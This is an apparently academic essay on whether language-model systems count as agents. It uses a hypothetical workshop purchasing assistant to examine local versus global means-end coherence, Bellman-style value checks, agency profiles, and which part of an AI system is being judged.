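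- *One conversation.* The workshop might ask for seals and then for a roll of gasket sheet out of the same £600. The assistant fails if it quietly cancels the seals to pay for the sheet.
- *Neighbouring states in a plan.* The assistant's rating of each situation has to match its rating of the best situation it can reach from there in one step. If it rates a supplier's page highly, the page must lead to something it rates just as highly.

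A single conversation may contain several tasks, and a long task may continue across several conversations if the scaffold restarts the model from saved notes.

Even a test of a single means-end link should allow the agent time to adjust. In *The Extended Theory of Instrumental Rationality and Means-Ends Coherence*, Brunero describes a swimmer who intends to race tomorrow and believes that this requires intending to register, but does not intend to register. This need not be irrational, because updating one's attitudes takes time and the swimmer may reasonably trust that the intention will come before it is too late. To rule this out, Brunero adds that the swimmer has had plenty of time to reflect and that registration is about to close. A tester could do the same for the assistant by leaving one supplier with one set of seals, putting the relevant note in the model's context, and making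 the next output the last chance to order.

### Some, but not all

Cherniak (1981) argues in *Minimal Rationality* that to have beliefs and desires at all, a creature must attempt "some, but not necessarily all" of the actions that, according to its beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. It must also draw some of the sound inferences that look useful to it.

He reaches this answer by ruling out the alternatives. If beliefs required no rationality, someone could believe that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, want to live, and never conclude that it is time to leave the valley. Ascribing beliefs to such a person wouldn't help us predict what they do. If beliefs required perfect rationality, nobody would have any. In 1981, some mathematicians had wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes)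 follows from the axioms of number theory. Nobody took their failure to find out as evidence that they didn't accept the axioms. More computing power wouldn't remove the problem, since even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy would be finite. Aiming at the ideal would even be irrational, because checking every consequence of one's beliefs takes time from more urgent things.

Cherniak thinks that in many situations the assumption of perfect rationality is closer to phlogiston theory than to a harmless simplification like the ideal gas laws, because perfect rationality would make most of mathematics trivial and real people are nowhere near that.

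Requiring only "some" appropriate actions is very permissive. An assistant that ordered parts at random would eventually order the right one, and would then have done something appropriate to mending the pump. Cherniak therefore adds a condition of "negative rationality", which requires the creature also to refrain from enough of the actions that are inappropriate to its beliefs and desires. A tester applying this condition would count wrong orders as well as right ones.

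Some lapses are also more serious than others. In Cherniak's example, someone who is thinking both that trumpet practice angers the landlord and that they are practising right now can hardly fail to conclude that they are angering the landlord. Missing this is more forgivable if the two beliefs have not come to mind together. For the assistant, the nearest equivalent is probably whether a note is in the model's context or in a file the model hasn't opened. Ordering the wrong part is a worse failure if the right part number was in the context.

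Dennett asked how to choose a standard once we settle for less than perfection. Cherniak answers that the standard should depend on the psychology of the particular creature, including which inferences are easy for it and how its memory works. We have a rough everyday theory of this for people, but it may not carry over to language models. A tester should therefore find out which inferences a model can reliably make before treating a missed one as incoherence.

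Human memory also explains why people are more coherent locally than globally. They recall different subsets of their beliefs in different situations, so conflicting beliefs may never come to mind together. Davidson doubted that we could make sense of someone who preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Cherniak replies that people's preferences are often inconsistent, and that this inconsistency is frequently the best explanation of what they say and do. A test of agency that required global coherence would exclude people, who are the clearest examples of agents we have.

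### Irrational over a week but at no moment in it

Testing one link at a time can miss a failure that appears only over a longer span. Suppose the workshop wants the seals "soon" and leaves the assistant free to look for a better price. One more search takes a minute, may save a few pounds and won't make the order late. The same is true after each search, so an assistant that always reasons this way never orders anything. Yet it is never means-end incoherent, because it never believes that it must order *now*.

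Tenenbaum (2023) argues in *Precis of rational powers in action* that nearly everything we do has this structure. His example is someone baking a cake who stops to listen to the radio. One more moment of listening never ruins the cake, but enough moments do. He concludes that whether someone is rational over an interval depends on more than whether they are rational at each moment in it. The argument relies on the goal being vague. If the last delivery van left at noon, there would be a last moment to order, and a test of one link could catch an assistant that let it pass.

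Decision theorists may answer that there is always a best moment to stop, even if nobody can identify it. Tenenbaum responds with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that gives her electric shocks and receives $100,000 each time she permanently raises the setting by an amount she can hardly feel. Each increase seems worth the money, but after enough of them she is in agony and would give it all back. If there were a last setting at which she could rationally stop, it would be irrational to go one higher. Yet it is hard to believe that someone whose bad back already hurts exactly as much as that setting would be irrational to accept a single offer of $100,000 for an increase they can't detect. Tenenbaum infers that the self-torturer may rationally refuse the money at many points, and that rationality requires only that she do so in time.

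Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, accepts that an agent's rationality at each moment doesn't settle whether she is rational over the whole period, but doubts that every moment can be faultless when the whole is irrational. She distinguishes what someone completes in a moment from what they are in the middle of doing. Someone who wants to write a book but never does may, on a given afternoon, already be frittering away her life. If so, she is irrational that afternoon because what she is doing is incompatible with her end, even if watching one more programme is not irrational in itself.

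In *Rational Powers in Interaction*, Tenenbaum (2023) replies that frittering away one's life is unlike crossing a street. A person can be crossing a street without ever reaching the other side, but if the author reforms and writes the book, she wasn't frittering her life away after all. So on the afternoon in question, it isn't yet settled what she is doing. He adds that his theory would lose little if he retreated to the weaker claim, which Andreou accepts. A tester faces much the same problem on either view. Even if Andreou is right, the author is irrational that afternoon because of a disposition that extends beyond it, and observing only that afternoon won't easily reveal the disposition.

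Brunero objects that Tenenbaum's theory applies only to ends that someone is already pursuing. Brunero's swimmer has decided to race but hasn't done anything about it, and still seems irrational. Tenenbaum answers that turning down a party because of the race would already count as pursuing that end, and that if the swimmer has done nothing at all, the conflict may be among their beliefs. But the swimmer does look incoherent, and a check on one link would detect that while a record of actions would not. The endless search is the reverse case, so a tester needs both kinds of check.

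Tenenbaum also holds that someone is irrational if they pursue an end but knowingly fail to pursue any means sufficient for it. Brunero imagines Patty, a head of department who wants permission to hire a logician. She knows that blackmailing the dean would work but refuses to do it. Instead she lobbies colleagues, without knowing whether that will be enough. She doesn't seem irrational. Tenenbaum would say that her end is now only to *try* to get the hire, and lobbying is sufficient for that. Brunero objects that this reply would also excuse someone who could get the hire by collecting a form from the mathematics building but won't go because of a phobia. The assistant could face a choice like Patty's if the only sure way to get the seals were to give a false trade account number. A tester who marked its refusal as incoherent would be counting a scruple as a failure to pursue the end.

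### Values that must fit their neighbours

Local checks can sometimes establish something about a whole plan. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (Wentworth, 2024) illustrates this with a cache, a store of results that a program keeps to avoid recomputing them. The example cache holds the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. If the cache has 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we can tell that at least one of them is wrong without looking at any other entry. If every such check passes and the first two entries are right, the whole cache is right.

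A planner can store values in the same way. Let *V*(*s*, *t*) be the worth of the best final outcome that the system can still reach from situation *s* at time *t*. For every time before the last, the stored values should satisfy

*V*(*s*, *t*) = max over actions *a* of *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1)

where *s*′ is the situation that action *a* leads to. This is a Bellman condition. At the last step, *V* is simply the worth of the outcome. If the condition holds everywhere, a system that always moves to the neighbour with the highest value will get the best final outcome available.

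Suppose the right seals are worth 10 to the assistant and the wrong ones 0. Supplier A's page lists both kinds, and supplier B's lists only the wrong kind. The value of B's page should therefore be 0, but an error has changed it to 12.

| State | Leads to | Correct value | Stored value | Best stored value one step on | Condition holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A's page or B's page | 10 | 10 | 12 | No |
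| A's page | Right or wrong seals | 10 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| B's page | Wrong seals | 0 | 12 | 0 | No |
| Right seals | End | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Wrong seals | End | 0 | 0 | – | – |

The one bad entry breaks the condition at B's page and at the start. An incoherent value does harm only if it affects the route, as this one does. The assistant prefers 12 to 10, so it goes to B's page, where it can order only the wrong kind of seal, and the workshop doesn't get the seals it needs. If the error had changed the entry to 8 instead, the condition would still fail at B's page, but the assistant would go to A's page and order the right seals.

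The condition applies whatever the assistant wants. If it wanted the wrong seals, the correct values would be different, but they would have to fit together in the same way. The stored values don't fit any ranking of final outcomes. For B's page to be worth 12, the wrong seals would have to be worth 12. But A's page leads to the wrong seals too, so it would have to be worth at least 12, and its stored value is 10.

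Language models have no table of values that a tester can read, so Wentworth also considers what we can learn from choices alone. An assistant that goes to B's page and orders the wrong seals seems to want those seals. When the tester starts the same assistant on A's page, it orders the right ones. The two choices fit a single ranking of final outcomes only if the assistant is indifferent between the two kinds of seal. The tester had to start the assistant on a page it would not have gone to by itself to find the incoherence.

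Wentworth leaves out chance and approximation, which matter a lot over long tasks. A comment on *Agency and Coherence*, a post about how local consistency adds up, points out that every real agent has some chance of error at each step. If that chance is 1% and the errors are independent, the probability of completing *n* steps without one is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 89% for 12 steps and 50% for 69. A system can therefore pass nearly every test of a single link and still fail about half of its long tasks.

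### When each step can be its own reward

The table excluded some sets of values only because nothing but the final outcome counted. Suppose the assistant may also care about the steps themselves, so that taking action *a* in situation *s* has a worth of its own, *r*(*s*, *a*, *t*). The condition becomes

*V*(*s*, *t*) = max over *a* of [*r*(*s*, *a*, *t*) + *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1)]

Now take any values at all, however badly corrupted, and define

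*r*(*s*, *a*, *t*) = *V*(*s*, *t*) − *V*(*s*′, *t* + 1)

The sum in the square brackets then equals *V*(*s*, *t*) for every action, so all the actions tie for best and the condition always holds. In the example, going from the start to A's page gets a worth of 0 and going to B's page gets −2. On A's page, ordering the right seals gets 0 and ordering the wrong ones gets 10. Ordering from B's page gets 12. With these numbers the corrupted table is perfectly coherent, and it describes an assistant for which buying from supplier B is worth a lot in itself.

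Wentworth shows that any set of values fits some short-term utility function. Similarly, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behaviour if utilities apply to whole histories of actions, since one can assign the highest utility to whatever the system did. Piper's stone, which "wants" to be lower at every point on the hill, is an informal version of the same problem.

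So any behaviour can pass a test of coherence between neighbouring steps until someone fixes the end independently of the steps. One way to do this is to count only final outcomes, as the table did. That is too strict as a general rule, because people care about how they act as well as where they end up. A reply to Wentworth's post gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually and also wants to act with honour all the time. The workshop might likewise tell the assistant never to give a supplier a false company name. Such concerns don't undermine the test if the tester writes them down before seeing what the assistant does, rather than adding them afterwards to explain away a bad purchase.

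The other readings of "local" have the same weakness. In reply to this kind of worry, Katja Grace (2021) argues that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs the system actually has, not on whether an observer can rationalise its behaviour. That seems right, but it helps testers only if they can find out what those preferences and beliefs are, and philosophers disagree about what having them involves.

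### Unity of purpose

Shea (2025) argues in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* that instrumentalists and realists about goals derive coherence from different sources. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes the instrumentalist view that a system is more of an agent the more its behavior adapts as beliefs and goals would predict. A realist also requires internal states that represent the goals and take part in the system's computations.

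Suppose one of the assistant's internal states represents the goal of saving money and another represents the goal of getting the seals quickly. The assistant pays £40 for express delivery. On the next turn it cancels to save the money, and on the turn after that it pays for express delivery again. Each step is a sensible means to whichever goal is in control at the time, so the assistant passes a test of every link.

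An instrumentalist would find it hard to ascribe either goal to this assistant, because neither predicts what it will do next. The instrumentalist account therefore already requires some coherence, whereas a realist could ascribe both goals, since both internal states exist however badly they work together. Shea concludes that realists must also require an agent to have ways of keeping its goals from undermining one another, such as weighing them against each other in a fairly stable way. His human example is someone at a buffet who wants both the food and their friends' respect. If they put the food first at one moment and the respect first at the next, they might get neither.

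In a 2026 summary of the paper, Shea adds that the need for such mechanisms grows as systems become more sophisticated. A thermostat can't work against itself because it has only one target. A system that pursues many goals and plans for each has many opportunities to undo with one action what it achieved with another.

Shea allows that coherence could come from training as well as from design, so the "mechanism" need not be a central supervisor. In a passage that *Agency and Coherence* quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that limited creatures can obey local relations that add up to global coherence even though nothing inside them enforces it at every point. Wentworth's table illustrates this on a small scale. Its correct values lead the assistant to the right seals although no entry represents the whole plan, but only because they all derive from the same final outcomes. The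 two goals in the delivery case could each have their own correct table, and the assistant would still go back and forth.

A purely local criterion is too weak to be sufficient for agency, because the assistant that keeps changing the delivery would pass it. Passing is also weak evidence that the assistant has one end rather than a series of unrelated impulses. The criterion could still be a necessary condition, since a necessary condition can be weak without being false. If Shea is right, agents need some unity of purpose, but they may need means-end links as well.

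A whole task seems a better unit for testing than a single link. It is long enough for one end to govern many steps, for competing goals to interfere with each other, and for endless searching to show up as a failure. The tester can also fix the end in advance. Requiring coherence across everything a system ever does would be too strict, since people often lack it, and Shea himself describes substantial incoherence as normal in human action. Some systems may exist only within one context, and for them the choice of span also depends on what the tester is judging.

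### A minimum, and degrees above it

Shea treats unity of purpose as one dimension along which a system can be more or less of an agent. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, likewise replaces the question of whether a system is an agent with a profile of its agency. The profile covers how goal-directed and autonomous the system is, and its abilities to affect its surroundings directly, plan for the long term and act for reasons.

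The capacity thesis is compatible with degrees of capacity. Some people can swim the Channel and others only one length of a pool, but someone who sinks at once can't swim at all. Similarly, on Cherniak's condition, a creature that never draws a useful conclusion from its supposed beliefs doesn't have those beliefs. Above that minimum, creatures differ in how many such conclusions they draw. The boundary is vague because no particular inference obviously marks it, but there are clear cases on either side, such as an assistant that chose its parts at random, which would fall below it.

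Once a system meets the minimum for agency, there may be no single answer to how much of an agent it is. One purchasing assistant might keep working toward buying a pump for fifty steps but ask the workshop to approve each one. Another might buy anything without asking but lose track of the pump by the tenth step. The first is more coherent and the second is more autonomous, but their behavior doesn't determine how much weight each quality should get.

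## What else agency may require

The capacity to fit means to ends may not be necessary for agency, in which case the workshop's purchasing assistant could lack it and still be an agent. It may also not be sufficient. The assistant could then have this capacity, or behave exactly as if it did, and pass every coherence test without being an agent.

### Swimming without a plan

A paramecium is a single cell covered in tiny hairs. When it bumps into an obstacle, it reverses the beat of the hairs, backs off, turns and swims away. Presumably it hasn't worked out that backing off is a way to get past the obstacle. It is less clear whether the paramecium does the swimming or the swimming merely happens in it, as digestion does.

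Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, counts some single-celled organisms as agents. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, quotes Burge's definition of action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that issues from the individual's central behavioural capacities and not purely from sub-systems. A knee-jerk reflex doesn't qualify, because it bypasses central control. A paramecium's swimming plausibly does, because its hairs have to beat together to move the cell. The definition mentions no beliefs, intentions or reasons. If it is right, and the paramecium has no ends or beliefs to fit together, then *A* can hold without *R* and the capacity thesis is false.

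Burge's definition depends heavily on the word "central", but a single cell has no nervous system. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, considers what the centre could be, including the cell's nucleus, and concludes that Burge's account is trivial because no observation could refute it. He still thinks simple organisms can be agents. He argues that creatures such as the alga *Chlamydomonas* head for the best place overall, given several features of their surroundings that often favour different directions. He counts this as agency without deciding whether the organisms represent anything. So the case against necessity doesn't rest on Burge's definition alone.

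Defenders of the capacity thesis can reply that this is a different and thinner notion of agency. *Two kinds of purposive action* draws a similar contrast between agents that care only about the outcome and agents that act for reasons, which are aware of their reasons as reasons and act partly because of that awareness. The reply would be empty if it only relabelled the paramecium, and too strong if it restricted real agency to creatures that reflect on their reasons. Hurley, in *Making Sense of Animals*, describes a level in between. An animal can try one means, fail, and try another for the same end, without any concept of a reason. Because it can change its means while keeping its end, it can fit the two together well or badly.

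If Burge or Pollon is right, the capacity thesis does not hold for agency in the broadest sense, though it can still hold for anything that does one thing *in order to* bring about another.

### A thermostat, a chess program and an enormous table

A thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on when the room cools to 17°C. One could describe it as wanting the room at 20°C, believing the room is colder, and taking the necessary means. On that description, it is never incoherent.

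Dennett's approach gives one reason to exclude the thermostat. As Wong explains, we can often predict what an artefact will do from what it is for (the design stance). That is enough for a thermostat, so ascribing beliefs and desires to it adds nothing. Hurley's condition also excludes it, because it has only one means to its end. If someone leaves a window open, it keeps the heating on and does nothing else. A simpler reason is that a system can be incoherent only if its intention can be missing while its end and belief are present. In the thermostat, a single switch serves as all three, so it cannot be incoherent, and its perfect record is not evidence of agency.

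A chess program is harder to exclude. It works out where each move would lead, and if the opponent blocks one attack it finds another. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that something is an agent because it can model what would happen if it acted in various ways. A program that searches ahead seems to have this ability, at least on the board. Dung also lists a chess engine as a minimal example of goal-directedness. But in his condition on planning, a system's sensitivity to what leads to what must be learned to count towards agency. A program that taught itself by playing could meet this condition, while one whose programmers wrote in all its chess knowledge would not. Dung separates the two, even if they make the same moves, because a system that can't learn such relations can't adjust when they change. Anyone who thinks that even the self-taught program is not an agent must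 require something beyond *R*.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the most extreme case, a machine in which programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. A purchasing version would store the next sensible step for every possible series of web pages and messages. It would order the right seals, change supplier when stock ran out, and pass any coherence test that fitted within its table. But the machine works nothing out, because the programmers chose all the means to its ends in advance.

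A purely behavioural account has trouble excluding this machine. Dung's minimal notion of goal-directedness follows Dennett and requires no deeper cognitive state, so the machine seems to have it. But the machine fails his other conditions. It has learned nothing, and it has no beliefs on the account he adopts, which requires states of information that can combine with one another and with different motives, as the entries in its table cannot. *Agency as a functional kind* would exclude the machine because it does not model outcomes. Wong argues more generally that we would stop calling a system an agent if we found no plausible internal architecture for agency, even if the system met strict behavioural criteria.

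Whether Block's machine refutes the criterion depends on how we read *R*. If *R* requires only the right dispositions to behave, the machine has *R*, and *R* is not sufficient for agency. If *R* requires that a system's own ends and beliefs produce the steps, the machine lacks *R* but still passes the tests. The second reading fits the definition better, since instrumental rationality means taking the steps one *believes* one's ends require. On that reading, the machine is an objection to the tests, because P(*T* | not-*R*) would be 1 for it.

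Nobody could build a complete table. If the assistant could meet any of 100 different pages or messages at each step, a table for purchases of *n* steps would need about 100ⁿ entries, or 10²⁴ for twelve steps. A complete table therefore can't explain how a real system copes with pages it has never seen, though a partial one might explain how a system passes on familiar tasks.

### Where a system's goals come from

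Embodied accounts exclude all three machines at once, on the ground that none of them has goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply three conditions, which on their approach are each necessary and together sufficient:

- *Individuality*: the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so distinguishes itself from its environment.
- *Normativity*: this process gives the system its norms. It would break down without certain actions, so some things are good for it and others bad.
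- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its behaviour, because it regulates its exchanges with the environment according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its parts and its membrane, which makes sugar good for it and poison bad, and it steers towards sugar and away from poison. The third condition is needed because others can serve a system's norms. A nurse's care, for example, is good for a hospital patient but is not the patient's action.

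Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models fail the first two conditions. People and machines maintain the models, nothing the models output keeps them in existence, and developers set the standard that training enforces. Models only partly fail the third condition. A model reacts to prompts, but it also processes its own earlier output, and a scaffold with memory and tools gives it more influence over its later inputs. Barandiaran and Almendros call what such a system does an "operation", which an outsider can describe in terms of means and ends, and reserve "action" for what an agent defines for itself. On their account, the purchasing assistant could be perfectly coherent and still perform only operations, not actions.

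One piece of their evidence looks weak. They say that a model never detects its mistakes unless someone prompts it to, yet they also report that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models. This doesn't undermine their main argument, because even if a model detects its own errors, its existence doesn't depend on doing so.

A more serious worry is that goals may not have to come from self-maintenance. A clerk orders seals because an employer wants them, and a hunger striker pursues an end that endangers life. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that people also maintain an identity made up of habits and commitments, and that particular tasks belong to a network of interests that preserves it. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, similarly place goals in a network of means-end relations tied to the self-maintenance of an organism's patterns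 of perceiving and moving. This answer accounts for the clerk and the hunger striker, but it weakens the link to biology and makes it harder to say why software could never maintain such an identity. Dung argues that no account should exclude artificial agents in advance, because an account that did so would have to deny agency to a machine that matched a human in both behaviour and functional organisation. An embodied theorist could reply that a machine with nothing at stake wouldn't match a human in functional organisation.

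van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, deliberately require neither life nor consciousness. On their model, three things always influence what an agent does and which goals it forms:

- its *accessible history*, meaning what it has learned and achieved as an individual;
- its *adaptive repertoire*, the ways in which it can interact with its surroundings, which it can extend;
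- its *external environment*.

The agent's actions and goals must change these factors in turn. An agent must also be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones, like a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone and then starts cracking other things.

This model excludes the thermostat and Block's machine, which never extend what they can do, and an ordinary chess program, which never forms a goal outside chess. It also excludes single-celled organisms, because their reactions seem to depend on what kind of organism they are rather than on what each has learned. It therefore denies agency to the bacterium, which the other account treats as a prime example of an agent. Someone who required everything on both lists in order to be cautious would be combining two theories that disagree about what agency is.

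In 2024, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that language models were not yet agents, but that two existing systems had the parts needed to make one. The first was a simulated town in which language models controlled the inhabitants and stored their experiences. When one character invited others to a Valentine's party, those who accepted changed their plans for the day, and the system added the changes to their memories. The second, Coscientist, planned and ran chemistry experiments with real equipment but kept nothing from one experiment to the next. They suggested combining the first system's memory with the second's tools and letting the combined system learn to use new tools or write its own. An assistant that remembered the wrong seals, wrote itself a program to check part numbers and began keeping a list of outdated ones would come close to what they described.

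Probably not every agent needs all this. The hero of the film *Memento*, to whom Barandiaran and Almendros compare language models, can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Without the notes he would struggle to carry out a long plan, but he could still open a door in order to leave. Learning from experience seems to affect how much an agent can do more than whether it acts.

### Mistakes, malfunctions and blame

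*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) gives a different reason to doubt that language models are agents. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog, and is mistaken if there is no dog there. A thermometer reading of 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people built the thermometer and read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it isn't mistaken. Philosophers call this "aboutness" intentionality. It is intrinsic when a state means something to the system that has it, as the thought does, and derived when the meaning comes from outside the system, as with the thermometer.

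Keshet's argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take its actions as its own, so that it can answer for them or disown them.
3. Language models have neither.
4. So language models are not morally responsible.

(He also identifies this sort of agency with the free will that responsibility requires, but the conclusion follows without that step.)

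For the third step, Keshet argues that models learn statistical relations between words without contact with what the words refer to, and that drawing at random from a list of likely words is not choosing among them. The second point is right, and it applies to the purchasing assistant that writes the wrong digit one time in five. But it shows only that randomness doesn't create agency, not that it rules agency out, since people's actions can also vary for no reason and still be actions.

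The implications of derived meaning are less clear. The assistant's note "only part 4471 fits" is about a seal because of how people use those words, yet the note can still determine which part the assistant orders. On an instrumentalist view, that influence on behaviour may be enough for belief. On a realist view that demands intrinsic meaning, the assistant has no beliefs or ends, and so lacks *R* as well. Whether meaning must be intrinsic is therefore part of the dispute about what *R* requires, not a condition additional to *R*. Coherence tests can't settle that dispute, because the difference between intrinsic and derived meaning doesn't depend on how the system behaves. Keshet replies to functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. But functionalists also care about what happens between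 input and output, so this reply doesn't fully answer them.

Keshet supports the first step by contrasting someone who deliberately deceives with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. The seizure isn't an action, so the contrast shows that responsibility requires agency, but not that agency requires owned commitments. A toddler who throws a bowl on the floor to see it break is a better test case. The toddler acts, and uses a means to an end, but can't answer for the act as an adult could. If owning commitments requires that ability, then only responsible agents need to own commitments, not agents in general.

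The same case helps sort the other conditions into those for agency and those for responsibility. Self-maintenance can't make an agent responsible, since bacteria maintain themselves and aren't held responsible for what they do. Toddlers and monkeys learn and form new goals, so these abilities too are conditions for agency in general, if they are conditions at all. Intrinsic intentionality could be a condition for both, since a toddler's thoughts presumably mean something to the toddler. Dung sets moral agency aside as a special form that agency in general doesn't require. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, treats training by reward as the basis of agency in artificial systems and then asks separately whether such an agent could deserve praise, blame or punishment.

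### What training by reward adds

Keshet describes training as learning to predict human text, followed only by sampling, and omits the later stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward). That stage is central to Butlin (2022), who argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not.

In supervised learning, developers compare each output with a right answer, regardless of what the output leads to. In reinforcement learning, an output can change what the system faces next, and training favours whatever brings the most reward over a whole episode. The system can therefore learn to take a step that earns nothing by itself because it makes a later reward possible. According to Butlin, both kinds of system satisfy Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce outputs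 selectively in response to inputs. However, only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs.

Whether a language model meets this condition depends on how it was trained. A model that has only learned to predict text would not be an agent on this view. If developers also rewarded it for completing purchases, it might learn to search a catalogue first. The search itself earns no reward, but it brings the right part number into the context, which makes a successful order more likely. A model that learned to search for that reason would seem to meet the condition. The case is weaker for a chatbot whose rewards came from ratings of single replies.

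Dung (2025) reports Butlin's (2023) argument that some reinforcement learners act for reasons. These systems choose actions by representing both what the actions lead to and how valuable the results are. Butlin concludes that they act on facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. Dung thinks this shows only a more advanced kind of goal-directedness. He suggests that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and endorse or revise them, is enough for acting for reasons in the traditional sense. He leaves open whether anything less would do. A paramecium can't reflect in this way and a toddler can do so only a little, so this looks like a condition on something close to responsible agency.

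### Profiles instead of a single line

These disagreements are easier to understand if "agent" covers several abilities that people usually have together, though a machine can have some without the others. The table applies the five dimensions of Dung's profile to the workshop's assistant.

| Dimension | What it takes to have some of it | The purchasing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking or maintaining certain states in many situations, despite disturbances | Has it, if it tries another supplier when the first runs out |
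| Autonomy | Starting to behave without being prompted | Has little, because it waits for an instruction |
| Efficacy | Affecting an environment without someone else carrying out each step | Has some, because it sends the order itself |
| Planning | A learned sensitivity to what is useful for later | Depends on its training |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Disputed |

Dung holds that nothing can score above zero on the other four dimensions without some goal-directedness. A robot that chose its movements at random would move and affect things, but it would not be an agent. So his view does set a threshold for agency, though a very low one. Bacteria and chess engines are above it, but a pocket calculator is below it because it doesn't keep seeking any state. One system is more of an agent than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some.

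van Lier and Muñoz-Gil defend a higher threshold on practical grounds. We rely on machines but trust agents like ourselves, they argue, so we need to know which of the two we are dealing with before we remove the fail-safes. Their own example of a cat that pushes mugs off tables suggests otherwise. The cat is an agent, and people respond by moving the mugs. Whether to trust something depends on its reliability and its grasp of what matters to others, and a verdict that it is an agent supplies neither.

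Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject both thresholds and dimensions. They argue that agency is a status people give to one another and to things in particular social settings, rather than a quantity inside a system. They point to a study in which some people found a chatbot agent-like and others did not. That disagreement doesn't rule out an underlying property, since people also disagree about whether a room is warm even though it has a temperature. Whether a model has learned to take steps that pay off later seems to be a fact about the model, whatever its users think. Their warning about incentives is more persuasive. A company that convinces the public that its software is an agent may be able to shift blame to the software.

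Legal decisions often require a yes or a no. A profile can supply one if the rule specifies which ability matters and how much of it is enough, just as a speed limit sets a cutoff on a continuous scale. A rule about when a person must approve a purchase could depend on efficacy, while a rule about whether a false statement was a lie would need something like intentionality. A rule could also require a minimum score on several dimensions. On Dung's view, a chess engine is an agent, so asking only whether a system is an agent would be a poor legal test.

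Such a rule would also have to specify whether it applies to a language model alone or to the model together with its scaffold. Under Dung's conditions, a language model alone lacks efficacy, but the same model has some when it runs in a scaffold that can pay suppliers.

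## Which part of an AI system is being judged

A test of whether preferences are consistent has no result until the tester specifies whose choices are being judged. Suppose the workshop's purchasing assistant compares three suppliers over three separate sessions. It picks A over B in the first, B over C in the second, and C over A in the third. If the tester is judging the language model behind all three sessions, the model fails, because no ranking of the suppliers fits its choices. If the tester is judging the assistant in a single session, there is too little evidence to test consistency, because one choice can't form a cycle.

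In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) call this the individuation problem. They point out that it arises even for someone who thinks a model's "beliefs" are only a useful fiction, because that person still has to decide which outputs to explain by the same beliefs. In the case of the purchasing assistant, there are at least six candidates for what is being judged.

| Candidate | What it includes | An example of incoherence |
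|---|---|---|
| The trained model | One set of weights, wherever it runs | Rankings of suppliers that conflict between sessions |
| The character | The careful buyer that training and instructions produce | The same buyer guards the budget in one purchase and ignores it in the next |
| One conversation | Everything in a single context | Ordering against a note written earlier in that context |
| The model with its scaffold | The model, its saved notes and its tools | Ordering on Tuesday against a note saved on Monday |
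| Several models together | For example, one that picks parts and one that books couriers | Two payments that each respect the budget but together exceed it |
| The company with its software | The workshop's staff, rules and programs | Staff cancel an order and the assistant places it again |

The computer itself is a poor candidate for the agent, because a service may process one conversation in New York, then Texas, then California, and a single chip may handle several customers' conversations at once.

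The tester should fix the subject before the test, just as the tester fixes the end, and should choose it by looking at how information passes from one step to the next. A tester who drew the boundary after seeing the results could leave out every session that caused trouble and end up with a perfect record. Beckmann and Butlin describe how Goldstein and Harvey Lederman look for entities whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing fairly simple, coherent sets of beliefs and desires, without slicing the system too finely. That is a sensible way to search for agents, but it comes close to choosing whichever candidate turns out to be coherent.

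### The agent of the context

Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, and argues for incoherence mainly across separate prompts. Suppose A and B can't both happen. In separate sessions, a model might give A a probability of 30%, B 40% and "A or B" 60%. In a single conversation, the model's first two answers would already be in its context when it got the last question, so a sufficiently powerful model would say 70%, the only answer consistent with them. The same model can therefore be incoherent across sessions but coherent within each one.

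Goldstein compares this with a resolute chooser, someone who makes their later choices fit their earlier ones. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Having explicitly chosen A over B and B over C, they stay with A when someone offers C, even though they prefer C at that moment. Goldstein leaves open whether the early choices gave them a coherent set of desires, or whether their desires are still incoherent and the earlier ones stop the later ones from taking effect.

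For the purchasing assistant, the difference would show up if the tester changed the order of the questions. An assistant that first chose between C and A might settle on a ranking with C at the top and then keep to it for the rest of the session. This doesn't seem to disqualify it, since people often pick a holiday more or less at random and then plan for it coherently. But consistent choices within one session show only that the assistant kept to a ranking, not that it had the ranking beforehand.

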